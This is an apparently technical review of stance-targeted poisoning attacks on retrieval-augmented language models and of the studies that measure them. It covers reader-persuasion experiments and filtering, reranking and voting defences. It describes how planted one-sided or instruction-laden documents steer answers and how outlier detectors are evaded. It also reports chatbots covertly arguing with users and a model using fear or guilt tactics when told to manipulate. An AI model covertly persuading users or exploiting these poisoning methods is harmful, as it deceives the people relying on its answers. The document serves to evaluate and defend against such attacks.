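The clean value is itself an estimate. Gong and colleagues list it separately for pro and con targets, but the target stance cannot affect it, because nothing has been planted and the measure ignores direction. The two values still differ by up to 0.03 within a category, which gives an idea of the error. An error of that size matters much more for a corrected value of 0.04 than for one of 0.25.

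### Results for single questions

The table shows OMSR and signed ASV for the attack in *FlippedRAG* on its 30 topics.

| Retriever and target | Llama-3 | Mixtral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, pro | 53%, 0.67 | 47%, 0.57 | 37%, 0.50 |
| Contriever, con | 53%, 0.70 | 47%, 0.40 | 47%, 0.60 |
| coCondenser, pro | 43%, 0.30 | 37%, 0.37 | 37%, 0.43 |
| coCondenser, con | 33%, 0.27 | 37%, 0.37 | 33%, 0.33 |
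| ANCE, pro | 53%, 0.47 | 57%, 0.53 | 47%, 0.53 |
| ANCE, con | 37%, 0.37 | 40%, 0.47 | 47%, 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, pro | 30%, 0.30 | 33%, 0.37 | 30%, 0.27 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, con | 40%, 0.33 | 40%, 0.30 | 37%, 0.23 |
| Average | 43%, 0.43 | 42%, 0.42 | 39%, 0.44 |

Chen and colleagues summarise these results as a 40% to 50% chance of success and a shift of about 0.46. The averages over the whole table are 41% and 0.43. Excluding the rows for the Qwen3 retriever, they are 44% and 0.47, so Chen and colleagues may have written the summary before adding those rows.

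With 30 topics, 53% is 16 answers, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 70%. Even the lower end is far above the 7% to 10% measured when a clean run is repeated, so the attack clearly works. But the interval is too wide to support most comparisons within the table. The generators' averages differ by only four percentage points in OMSR and 0.02 in ASV, and neither difference needs an explanation. Chen and colleagues nevertheless attribute Vicuna's lower OMSR to its weaker ability to follow instructions, and its larger ASV to the greater diversity of the other two models' answers.

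The paper also compares eight attacks. The retriever is Contriever and the generator Llama-3, to judge by the matching figures.

| Attack | Target pro | Target con |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in documents | 27%, 0.03 | 50%, 0.47 |
| Generated one-sided text ("disinformation") | 40%, 0.43 | 37%, 0.33 |
| Fixed sentence that disputes opposing documents | 40%, 0.40 | 27%, 0.17 |
| Generated text and fixed sentence together | 47%, 0.53 | 43%, 0.47 |
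| PAT triggers | 43%, 0.50 | 40%, 0.27 |
| GARAG | 10%, 0.03 | 13%, 0.07 |
| PoisonedRAG | 57%, 0.76 | 67%, 0.83 |
| FlippedRAG | 63%, 0.70 | 53%, 0.70 |

GARAG, an attack built to cause factual errors, does barely better than a repeated clean run. PoisonedRAG, adapted here to produce extreme opinions, beats FlippedRAG on three of the four figures. PoisonedRAG had the advantage of new text written for each question, while FlippedRAG only moves existing passages up the ranking.

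The last row gives 63% and an ASV of 0.70, but the main results give 53% and 0.67 for what appears to be the same setting. The retrieval figures are identical in both places, so the ranking didn't change. The difference between the percentages is three answers out of 30, about as many as moved towards the target in a repeated clean run. The researchers most likely generated the answers twice, though a copying error is also possible.

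The paper's headline claim, an average improvement of 16.7% over earlier methods, depends on which of the two figures is used. The claim probably comes from this table, where FlippedRAG averages 58.3% and PAT 41.7%, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. If the pro-target figure is 53%, the gap is 11.7 points.

### Results for topics and networks

With Contriever as the retriever, the attack in *Topic-FlipRAG* has an average absolute ASV of 0.48 to 0.50, which falls to 0.24 to 0.26 after the clean correction. With the ANCE and DPR retrievers, the corrected values are 0.18 to 0.23. The three attacks it is compared with score much lower with Contriever, at 0.09 to 0.14 for PoisonedRAG, 0.06 to 0.10 for Collision and 0.04 to 0.06 for PAT. These averages cover more than 80 topics with about 21 questions each, or some 1,700 questions in total.

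PoisonedRAG came out ahead in the comparison on single questions but far behind here, where the version tested puts only one of a topic's questions at the front of a document. How strong PoisonedRAG appears therefore depends on which version is used and how many questions it is tested on.

*DiscourseFlip* uses by far the largest set of questions (5,843) and sets the temperature to 0 to reduce chance variation. With the BGE retriever, signed ASV was 0.17 for pro and 0.26 for con with Llama 3.1, and 0.07 for pro and 0.21 for con with Qwen3. With the other two retrievers, it was between 0.06 and 0.11. These shifts are smaller than those in *FlippedRAG*, but each planted document had to influence answers to many more questions.

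Yang and colleagues tested five generators, but only Claude Opus 4.8 has a clean run. The last column below therefore gives half the distance between the pro and con scores, which is the average shift per direction.

| Generator | Score with pro documents | Score with con documents | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | -0.325 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | -0.424 | 0.40 |
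| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | -0.095 | 0.21 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | -0.353 | 0.39 |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 | -0.314 | 0.40 |

Each score covers up to 210 questions at the largest attack budget, and most have intervals of about ±0.1. Four of the generators have scores too close together to rank, while Gemma shifted about half as much as the others.

### What a sound comparison needs

An evaluator should first repeat the runs. A single clean run serves as the baseline for every attack in a study, so a chance lean in it affects every result. If the evaluator repeats both the clean and the attacked run five times and averages each question's scores, the chance variation of 0.09 in the earlier model falls to 0.04. Averaging also lowers the floor for absolute changes.

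A temperature of 0 takes less computation but doesn't remove the problem. In *DiscourseFlip*, about 4% of answers moved towards the target with no planted document in the context. Gong and colleagues chose 1.0 in the earlier study to match real use, and an operator who wants to know what users will see should do the same.

The comparison should also pair the runs by question. Some questions draw pro answers in every run, and comparing each question with itself removes that source of variation. For the ten invented answers, the standard deviation of the changes is 0.80, whereas treating the two runs as unrelated sets of answers would give 0.92. Pairing helps more when the answers to each question are more consistent. Even with pairing, a sample this small gives an imprecise estimate, and the 95% interval for the shift of 0.4 runs from -0.2 to 1.0.

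The interval for a difference between two runs should come from resampling whole topics, as it does for a single stance score. Each resample must use the same draw of topics for both runs, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

This interval includes chance variation between answers, because each sampled topic carries the variation in its own answers. It doesn't include effects on a whole run, such as an unannounced update to the generator between the clean and attacked runs. The evaluator can guard against these by alternating between the two conditions every few questions.

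For a significance test, Yang and colleagues use a related method. If two conditions have the same effect, it makes no difference which set of answers carries which name. The test therefore swaps the names at random, topic by topic, and recomputes the difference 5,000 times. The p-value is the share of swapped differences at least as large as the real one, with one added to both counts:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of swapped differences at least as large}}{5{,}001}$$

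The smallest possible result is 0.0002.

Studies of this kind make many comparisons, and some will look significant by luck. With eight independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Holm's method controls that chance by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplying the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. No adjusted value may be lower than the one before it. The table gives the Holm-adjusted p-values for the eight comparisons that Yang and colleagues made between defended and undefended runs.

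| p-value | Multiplier | Product | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00020 | 8 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 0.00020 | 7 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |
| 0.00020 | 6 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 |
| 0.00060 | 5 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 0.00120 | 4 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| 0.00300 | 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| 0.08818 | 2 | 0.1764 | 0.1764 |
| 0.09058 | 1 | 0.0906 | 0.1764 |

Six of the eight stay below 0.05. The adjustment changes only the strength of the evidence, not the size of any estimated effect.

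None of the three attack papers from the Wuhan group reports confidence intervals or significance tests for its stance results, but readers can test one comparison themselves. With a con target, *FlippedRAG* succeeded on 16 topics and PAT on 12. The evidence for FlippedRAG is strongest if it succeeded on all 12 of PAT's topics and four others. Even then, the two-sided probability that all four differences would favour the same attack by chance is $2\times(1/2)^4=0.125$, so the result isn't significant at the 5% level. Better evidence comes from the same comparison across four retrievers and two targets, where FlippedRAG was ahead in all eight cases, though these aren't independent because they use the same 30 topics.

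The same calculation applies to FlippedRAG's 14 comparisons with rival attacks (seven rivals, two targets each). After Holm's adjustment, only its advantage over GARAG could be significant, even with every result arranged in FlippedRAG's favour. If the 63% figure is correct, its advantage over hidden instructions with a pro target could also be significant. A test that used the size of each change might detect a few more differences. A study would need several times as many topics to rank the stronger attacks.

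## Measuring whether shifted answers change readers' opinions

A stance score describes text, but the main worry about a stance-targeted attack is its effect on readers. A reader may already hold the attacker's view, discount an answer that seems one-sided, or know the subject too well to be moved. Some readers also push back, as in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which tested chatbots that covertly argued for higher or lower defence spending. Conservative participants given the chatbot that argued for cuts were more likely to derail the conversation or reject its framing outright.

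A much larger Google DeepMind study also found that a model's output is a poor guide to its effect on people. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes how 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. When told to manipulate, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. How often it used these tactics did not reliably predict how much it influenced people. The results also differed between countries, so findings from students in one place may not apply elsewhere.

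### How a reader study works

The evaluator randomly assigns participants to a clean system or to the same system with planted documents in its corpus. Both groups ask about the same topics for the same number of rounds, then rate their opinions, usually from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support). Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in ratings too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the attack.

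A better design also asks for opinions beforehand. If $\bar b$ and $\bar a$ are a group's average ratings before and after use, and $d$ is again the target's direction (+1 for pro, -1 for con), the effect is

$$d\,\big[(\bar a_{\text{attacked}}-\bar b_{\text{attacked}})-(\bar a_{\text{clean}}-\bar b_{\text{clean}})\big]$$

Researchers need to subtract the clean group's change because opinions move even without an attack. For example, people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a chatbot argued against most participants' initial positions, and the researchers warn that, because of this tendency, the change from before to after the conversation is not a clean estimate of persuasion.

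Baseline ratings also make a small study more precise. If ratings before and after the session correlate at $r$, adjusting for the first rating gives a study of $n$ people roughly the precision of an unadjusted study of $n/(1-r^2)$ people. With a correlation of 0.8, 27 people give about the same precision as 75 without the adjustment. However, asking for an opinion just before the session may reveal the study's purpose, so the evaluator should ask some days earlier, among unrelated questions.

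Questions about whether participants noticed anything odd should come last, because they put people on guard. Participants also need to learn afterwards what happened. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen and colleagues explained the attack to everyone and let them ask for the clean system's answers.

### Three studies of people using an attacked system

For *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues split 54 college students into two groups of 27 without telling them the study's purpose. Each student used a question-answering service for three rounds on each of two topics, then gave a rating that the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The attack targeted the pro stance on whether people should become vegetarian, where the clean group averaged 0.45 and the attacked group 0.61. It targeted the con stance on whether humans should colonise space, where the clean group averaged 0.76 and the attacked group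 0.59.

The differences of 0.16 and 0.17 are each about one step on the seven-point scale. Whether they are significant depends on how much the ratings varied, and the paper's text gives no standard deviations. The ratings in *FlippedRAG* had standard deviations of 1.05 to 1.85 steps. With the lowest of these, a difference of 0.16 would be clearly significant, but with the highest, its 95% interval would just include zero. The differences were in the intended direction on both topics, which is some evidence of an effect. However, the students never gave their opinions beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start.

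*FlippedRAG* had the same group sizes and also asked participants for their opinions only after they had used the service. Chen and colleagues "invited 54 subjects", but don't say how they recruited them or whether they assigned them to groups at random. The control group used the service before the researchers planted anything and the other group used it afterwards, so events between the sessions could also have affected opinions. The first two numeric columns give average ratings from 1 to 7. The last two are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

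| Topic and target | Clean group | Attacked group | Shift towards target, with 95% interval | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms, pro | 4.88 | 5.55 | 0.67 (0.04 to 1.30) | 0.58 |
| Corporate income tax, con | 3.59 | 2.70 | 0.89 (0.22 to 1.56) | 0.73 |
| Medical aid in dying, con | 4.70 | 2.66 | 2.04 (1.08 to 3.00) | 1.16 |

All three shifts are significant at the 5% level, even after Holm's adjustment. On medical aid in dying, the attacked and clean groups were on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. The paper's headline figure, a 20% shift in "user cognition", is probably the average shift of 1.20 divided by the six steps between 1 and 7.

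*DiscourseFlip* has the best design of the three. Gong and colleagues randomly assigned 81 college students to three groups and asked two of the groups for their opinions before and after using the system. The topics were Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James, with four rounds on each. Opinions in the clean group stayed largely stable. In the attacked group, 51.85% of participants moved towards the target, and the average shifts were 22.57% of the scale for Biden and 23.72% for James. The paper's summary gives these results as 51% and 24%.

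The percentages fit groups of 27, so 51.85% would be 14 people (95% interval 34% to 69%). Some people in the clean group must also have moved by chance, but the text doesn't give their share. It is also unclear whether the average shifts cover everyone or only those who moved towards the target. If the averages cover only those who moved towards the target, the whole group moved by about 12% of the scale at most. If they cover everyone, the 14 must have moved more than two and a half steps on average, which is a lot for four rounds of answers.

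### Whether readers noticed

The third group in *DiscourseFlip* used the attacked system, but had to judge whether its answers showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Converted from percentages to people, the results were:

| Judgement | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated, and named the true target | 6 | 2 |
| Manipulated, but named another subject | 14 | 11 |
| Normal | 7 | 14 |

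The paper reports that over 85% of participants saw no manipulation or misidentified its target. That figure matches the last two rows, which contain 46 of the 54 judgements. But the first two rows contain 33 of the 54, so in 61% of the judgements participants thought someone had manipulated the answers. Some participants who named another subject may have noticed a real slant, because this attack works through answers on neighbouring subjects.

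The 61% is also hard to interpret, because nobody judged the clean system. People told to look for manipulation will sometimes find it in ordinary answers. A sound test would give half of this group clean answers and compare how often each half suspected manipulation. Ordinary users would probably notice less, because nobody has told them to look.

Readers who notice a slant may still be swayed by it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* cites earlier work in which recognising a chatbot's bias did not make people less susceptible to it, although prior knowledge of AI helped modestly. An evaluator should therefore ask participants for their opinions and then ask the same participants whether they suspected a slant. *DiscourseFlip* put these questions to different groups, so it can't show whether people who noticed the slant were less influenced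 by it.

### Small groups, few topics and immediate ratings

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $\delta$ standard deviations at the 5% level, a study without baseline ratings needs about

$$n=\frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group. With 27 per group, the true effect has to be about 0.76 standard deviations. Smaller effects reach significance only when chance exaggerates them, so significant results from small studies tend to be too large.

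A comparison with deliberate persuasion suggests that this happened here. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults rated political statements before and after talking to a language model that tried to persuade them. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The reported differences imply that the message shifted ratings by about 7 points on a 100-point scale and the conversation by about 10. The average shift in *FlippedRAG* is equivalent to 20 points. It would be surprising if answers from a question-answering service were twice as persuasive as a conversation with a model that was trying to persuade.

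The choice of topics may also have raised the figures. In its main experiment, *FlippedRAG* usually moved the answers on fewer than half of the topics, but readers' opinions differed on all three topics in the user study. Chen and colleagues call these three topics "designated" and don't explain how they chose them. They may have picked ones on which the attack had already worked. That would be reasonable for testing whether slanted answers affect readers, but the result would overstate the average effect of an attack. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of warnings to readers, openly chose 60 issues on which AI had already proved persuasive.

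A study with only two or three topics can't give a useful average across topics. The largest shift in *FlippedRAG* is three times the smallest, and opinions about a famous politician may respond differently from opinions about corporate tax. Adding participants would not solve this, because they would all rate the same few topics.

None of the three papers reports the stance of the answers that participants actually saw. Participants who word their questions differently may receive different documents, and some people assigned to the attacked system may see only balanced answers. If the evaluator saves every answer and labels its stance, the study can estimate how much opinion changes for a given change in the answers. Without those labels, the study can't be used to predict how a measured shift in answers would affect readers.

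All three studies also took their final ratings straight after use, so some participants may have repeated what they had just read without adopting it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained after one month. If opinions faded at the same rate in *Topic-FlipRAG*, the difference of 0.16 would fall to about 0.06. A second rating after a month would test this, as would a measure of behaviour. According to IBTimes UK, participants in the Google DeepMind study could sign a petition or donate part of a cash bonus. Either action is a stronger sign of a changed opinion than a rating on a scale.

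### Eight weeks of covert argument

The strongest evidence that hidden persuasion may have little effect is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

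Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a two-way policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the covert effect would run from about -0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations, even without adjustment for earlier opinions. The experiment was therefore large enough to rule out a covert effect close to the size of the open one.

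The 21 points look like the 20% in *FlippedRAG*, but the units differ. One is a change in the share of people who choose a side, and the other is a distance along a scale. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison:

| Treatment | Who raises the topic | Persuasion hidden? | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked RAG system, *FlippedRAG* | Researchers | Yes | 0.58 to 1.16 |
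| Covert chatbot, eight weeks | The user, if at all | Yes | 0.034 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | Researchers | No | 0.36 |

The covert chatbot and the attacked RAG system both try to persuade people without telling them, but every participant in the RAG studies spent several rounds on the chosen topic. In the eight-week experiment, people used the chatbot for their own purposes, and anyone who never mentioned the policy would have seen no arguments about it. The small effect in that experiment could mean that the policy seldom came up, that the covert arguments were weak, or both. It doesn't show that slanted answers have no effect on people who ask about the topic.

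The RAG studies can't show how much an attack would move public opinion. If a share $\pi$ of a system's users ask about the topic and their opinions move by $\delta$ on average, the average effect over all users is $\pi\delta$. For example, if 5% of users ask and their opinions move by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect over all users is 0.018 standard deviations, about half of the covert effect in the eight-week experiment. The RAG studies estimate $\delta$, imprecisely and probably too high, and don't estimate $\pi$.

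Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument applies only partly to RAG. An attacker can't make people ask about genetic testing either, but those who do ask have chosen the subject and want an answer. Many of them may be undecided, and an attack that changes only their opinions could still matter in a close vote or a medical decision. To estimate this risk, a field study would have to let people use an attacked system freely and record how often they asked about the topic.

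### Readers of a defended system

None of these studies measured the opinions of people using a defended RAG system. The three RAG papers test their defences only on documents, rankings and answers. We therefore don't know whether a defence that halves the shift in answers would halve the shift in opinions. The shift in opinions could fall by less than half if readers remember one vivid argument from an otherwise balanced answer, or by more if they discard a weak argument once they see the reply to it.

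Two of the persuasion studies tested ways to protect the reader instead of the system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a card shown before the conversation disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and its instructions. The card reduced persuasion on each of the 60 issues by an estimated 2 points or more. A RAG operator can't provide such a card, because the operator doesn't know that an attack is under way or which side it favours. The general warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* is more practical, since it told people only that language models can be prompted to persuade and may therefore give biased or selective information. Both studies used chatbots that argued with people, so their results may not apply to a service that cites documents.

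A direct test of a defence would need at least three groups of readers: one using a clean system, one using an attacked system, and one using an attacked system with the defence on. A fourth group, with the defence on and no attack, would show whether the defence itself changes opinions. If the attack moved readers by 0.36 standard deviations and the defence halved that, detecting the difference of 0.18 would take about 480 people per group, or about 175 if baseline ratings correlate with later ones at 0.8. With 27 per group, the defended and clean groups could easily show no significant difference even if the defence did nothing.

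## Testing defences that filter, rewrite or rerank documents

Most defences for RAG systems come from work on factual attacks. Each relies on a detectable difference between planted and genuine documents, such as odd wording, an unusually close match with the question, isolation from other documents, or a false claim. To test a defence on contested questions, researchers usually run the same attack with and without it and report how far the attack's success falls.

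### Filters for spam and unnatural text

A spam filter is designed to catch documents that an attacker has packed with words from the question so that they rank higher. Chen and colleagues scored documents for this with a method from web search and flagged every document above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the filter flagged 98% of PoisonedRAG's documents, which contain a copy of the question. It flagged only 25% of FlippedRAG's documents, along with 7% of clean ones.

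These rates matter less than the number of documents they apply to. The table applies the published rates to a hypothetical topic with 30 passages, five of which FlippedRAG has altered, so the poisoning share starts at 16.7%.

| Threshold | FlippedRAG documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Planted documents removed, of 5 | Genuine documents removed, of 25 | Poisoning share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
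| 0.30 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 16.4% |
| 0.25 | 9.0% | 2.0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.7% |
| 0.20 | 24.8% | 7.2% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.15 | 51.5% | 21.7% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 11.0% |
| 0.10 | 76.7% | 41.6% | 3.8 | 10.4 | 7.4% |

At a threshold of 0.2, the filter removes more genuine documents (1.8 of 25) than planted ones, and the share of planted documents falls by less than three percentage points. A threshold that removes most of the planted documents also removes ten of the genuine ones. Against PoisonedRAG, the 0.2 threshold would remove 4.9 of the five planted documents and the same number of genuine ones as before. A filter could also skew a clean system by removing more documents from one side than the other. The published rates can't be used to check for this because they don't separate pro documents from con.

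Chen and colleagues also tested the filter on one-sided text that a language model had written without the triggers found in FlippedRAG's documents. At a threshold of 0.2, the filter flagged 12% of this text, barely more than the 7% of clean documents it flagged. Documents that are one-sided but true would probably be about as hard to separate from clean ones.

Keyword density is a simpler check and gives the same result. Words from the question make up 18.4% of PoisonedRAG's documents, 6.4% of FlippedRAG's and 4.4% of clean ones. Chen and colleagues cite a guideline that 3% to 8% is normal for a web page.

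Perplexity filters look for clumsy text instead. A language model reads the document and estimates the probability of each word $w_i$ given the words before it. For a document of $n$ words,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

so text that the model finds surprising has a high perplexity. FlippedRAG's documents had perplexities similar to those of clean ones. When Gong and colleagues tested DiscourseFlip and three rival attacks, only Unic-RAG stood out, because it inserts instructions and unnatural triggers into its documents.

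The two studies reached different results on PoisonedRAG. Chen and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2 and found the attack's machine-written text unusually predictable. Gong and colleagues used Qwen-3 and found that the text's perplexity largely overlapped with that of genuine web pages. The different scoring models or the different genuine documents could explain this. An operator could also filter out text that is too predictable, but this would in effect test for machine writing and reject many honest documents.

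### Rewording the question and masking words

A paraphrasing defence uses a language model to reword the user's question before retrieval, on the assumption that planted documents match one particular wording and should rank lower for another. Chen and colleagues told their model to avoid the original words altogether. The table gives OMSR and signed ASV for each attack. The figures without the defence match the earlier results for a pro target, so the test probably didn't cover con targets.

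| Attack | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Generated one-sided text | 40%, 0.43 | 20%, 0.20 |
| PAT triggers | 43%, 0.50 | 30%, 0.30 |
| PoisonedRAG | 57%, 0.76 | 43%, 0.53 |
| FlippedRAG | 63%, 0.70 | 40%, 0.43 |

For FlippedRAG, the fall from 63% to 40% is seven of the 30 topics, from 19 to 12. If the defence stopped the attack on seven topics and enabled it on none, the two-sided p-value is 0.016. But the fall from the 53% in the paper's main results is only four topics, which gives a p-value of at least 0.125. All four attacks weakened, so paraphrasing probably helps, but 30 topics are too few to show how much.

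Rewording questions helped less against DiscourseFlip than against Topic-FlipRAG, because DiscourseFlip's documents already have to match many different questions. On political topics, DiscourseFlip's ASV fell by just under a quarter, from 19.1% to 14.6%, while Topic-FlipRAG's fell by more than a third, from 10.2% to 6.4%. Rewording also changes which genuine documents the system retrieves, so it could shift answers even without an attack. Neither study reports a test of reworded questions without an attack.

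Random masking is based on the assumption that a planted document ranks highly because of a few words. The system replaces a random share of the words with a placeholder, repeats this several times and averages the results, so that no short trigger can determine the ranking. Chen and colleagues found that FlippedRAG's success rose as the masked share went from zero to 30%, perhaps because masking also weakened the match between genuine passages and the question. Its success fell clearly only when more than half the words were masked, and the researchers warn that masking this many may badly damage ordinary retrieval.

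Gong and colleagues averaged three masked copies. The older attacks weakened substantially as masking increased, but DiscourseFlip did not, because the relevance of its documents is spread throughout their text.

### Reranking by similarity between documents

GRADA, a reranking method from 2025, assumes that a planted document closely matches the question but has little in common with the other documents retrieved. It takes more candidates than the context can hold, typically twice as many, and links them by similarity. Scores then pass along the links, much as in Google's original PageRank, so documents similar to many others rank higher than isolated ones.

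Gong and colleagues' figures appear to come from their sports topics.

| Attack | Planted document in context, before and after GRADA | ASV, before and after GRADA |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 20.3%, 16.8% | 11.1%, 8.1% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 35.9%, 25.0% | 16.7%, 15.2% |
| Unic-RAG | 16.4%, 6.8% | 7.3%, 5.7% |
| DiscourseFlip | 62.6%, 41.2% | 42.6%, 30.7% |

Of the four attacks, GRADA reduced DiscourseFlip's stance shift the most, but only by 28%. Measuring only retrieval can overstate the defence's effect on answers, by a factor of about three for two of the attacks. Topic-FlipRAG's documents reached the context 30% less often, but its stance shift fell by only 9%. For Unic-RAG, the falls were 59% and 22%.

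TrustRAG, another defence against factual attacks, clusters retrieved documents by similarity, removes those that look suspicious, and then has the model compare the rest with its own knowledge. Yang and colleagues object that documents can be similar in meaning but differ in stance. Documents for and against voting machines share most of their vocabulary, and a true document on either side fits with the others on the topic. Several planted documents that argue the same point may also form their own close group, which GRADA could then promote.

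Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, show that outlier tests can fail completely once planted documents are in the majority. They used factual questions from HotpotQA and detectors that measure either the spread of retrieval scores or the gaps between them. When a detector flagged the retrieved passages, the system declined to answer. With one planted passage per question, each detector caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's target. Each caught none of 96 when there were five planted passages per question, enough to fill the context, because the planted passages all had similar scores and none stood out. A test with only one planted passage per question would have made the detectors look nearly perfect.

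### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG relies on planted documents being a minority of the context. The generator first answers the question from each document separately. The system then extracts keywords from these answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and asks the generator to write a final answer from them. If a single planted document names the wrong chief executive, that name appears in too few answers to be kept. Chen and colleagues report that this defence limits attack success on factual questions to about 5% or less.

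On contested questions, FlippedRAG had an OMSR of 40% for pro and 47% for con under the same defence. Each cell in the table gives OMSR and signed ASV.

| Attack and target | Undefended | With RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG, pro | 63%, 0.70 | 40%, 0.27 |
| FlippedRAG, con | 53%, 0.70 | 47%, 0.30 |
| PoisonedRAG, pro | 57%, 0.76 | 37%, 0.33 |
| PoisonedRAG, con | 67%, 0.83 | 33%, 0.20 |
| Instructions hidden in documents, pro | 27%, 0.03 | 17%, 0.06 |
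| Instructions hidden in documents, con | 50%, 0.47 | 13%, -0.20 |

Chen and colleagues explain that a factual attack usually puts one specific wrong answer in its documents, whereas a one-sided passage contains many words that favour its side. Some of these words survive the count. A vote can also exaggerate a lean in the context. Suppose each of three documents independently has a probability $p$ of holding the target stance. The probability that at least two of them do is

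$$3p^2-2p^3$$

If an attack raises $p$ from 40% to 70%, this probability rises from 35% to 78%. Gong and colleagues left RobustRAG out of their tests on the grounds that voting favours the majority view and so increases polarisation.

OMSR and ASV lead to different conclusions about RobustRAG. For FlippedRAG with a con target, OMSR fell by only two topics out of 30, which suggests that the defence did almost nothing, but ASV fell by more than half. Fourteen answers still moved towards con by at least one step each, yet the net movement was only nine steps, so other answers must have moved at least five steps towards pro.

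The last row is stranger because the net movement was six steps towards pro, even though four answers moved towards con. The other answers must have moved at least ten steps towards pro in total. An attack aimed at con is unlikely to have caused that. It probably came from RobustRAG itself or from chance, and a clean run with RobustRAG switched on would help to show which.

RobustRAG also requires a lot of computation, because the number of calls to the generator grows with the number of documents. Chen and colleagues tested only the keyword version because the other version, which combines next-word probabilities, took too long to run.

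### Safeguards for opinions

Gong and colleagues tested two defences against opinion manipulation. In one, a model rewrites each retrieved document in neutral language while keeping its facts. This defence assumes that the slant lies in the tone. Rewriting stopped Unic-RAG almost completely by removing its hidden instructions, but had a limited effect on attacks that use evidence and argument. For example, if a document lists four true drawbacks of genetic testing and no benefits, a neutral rewrite will still omit the benefits.

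The other defence tells the generator to stay neutral on a named topic. This assumes that the operator knows which topic needs protection and that the attacker will target it directly. Most of the attacks lost much of their effect, but DiscourseFlip, which also works through neighbouring subjects, kept about 60% of its coverage and 45% of its ASV. The defence still removed more than half of the stance shift, which is better than paraphrasing or GRADA did against this attack, though the comparison is rough because the tests differed in topics.

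The generators in these tests probably make all the defences look weaker than they would in a commercial product. Both were eight-billion-parameter models modified to remove their tendency to refuse, and both were prompted to treat the context as the absolute truth. A model that follows its documents this closely does little to resist planted text that gets past a defence.

### When the planted text is true

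*Epistemic Bias Injection* shows how fact-checking can backfire as a defence. The researchers ran an automated fact-checker on genuine passages and on planted ones, true but one-sided, that a model had written about 452 contested questions. The checker gave no verdict on about 70% of sentences in either group. Among the rest, it supported 73% to 79% of the planted claims, depending on which side they favoured, and 63% of the genuine ones. A filter that removed passages with many refuted claims would therefore remove genuine passages more often than planted ones. The checker judges each sentence alone, so it may reject a claim that is correct in context, and the model may have chosen facts that are easy to confirm.

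The same study found that existing rerankers designed to vary the viewpoints in the context were largely ineffective. Its own defence, BiasDef, filters passages by their position on the paper's polarity scale, and reduced the bias in answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6. BiasDef is promising because it filters by stance directly, but the same scale is used to choose the attack's passages and to measure the result. A separate stance judge would show whether the improvement extends beyond that scale.

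*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), which proposes defences based on a model's attention to each passage, explicitly states another common assumption, that attackers plant text to produce one specific response. The paper cautions that this may not hold for attacks on other behaviour, such as writing style. It doesn't hold for stance attacks, because a model can oppose genetic testing, for example, in many ways.

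### What a fall in attack success leaves out

A defence changes answers whether or not anyone has planted anything. Dahal and Xiong therefore record four answers to every question: clean and attacked, each with the defence off and on. With the defence on, some attacked answers lose the attacker's target and others gain it. If $P$ is the share of questions on which the defence prevents the target answer and $J$ the share on which it introduces one, the net reduction is

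$$N=P-J$$

In one test with 100 HotpotQA questions and one planted passage for each, an adapted version of TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers but introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Counting only the prevented answers would have suggested that the defence stopped a third of the attacks. With nothing planted, TrustRAG also increased the number of answers containing the target by 12.

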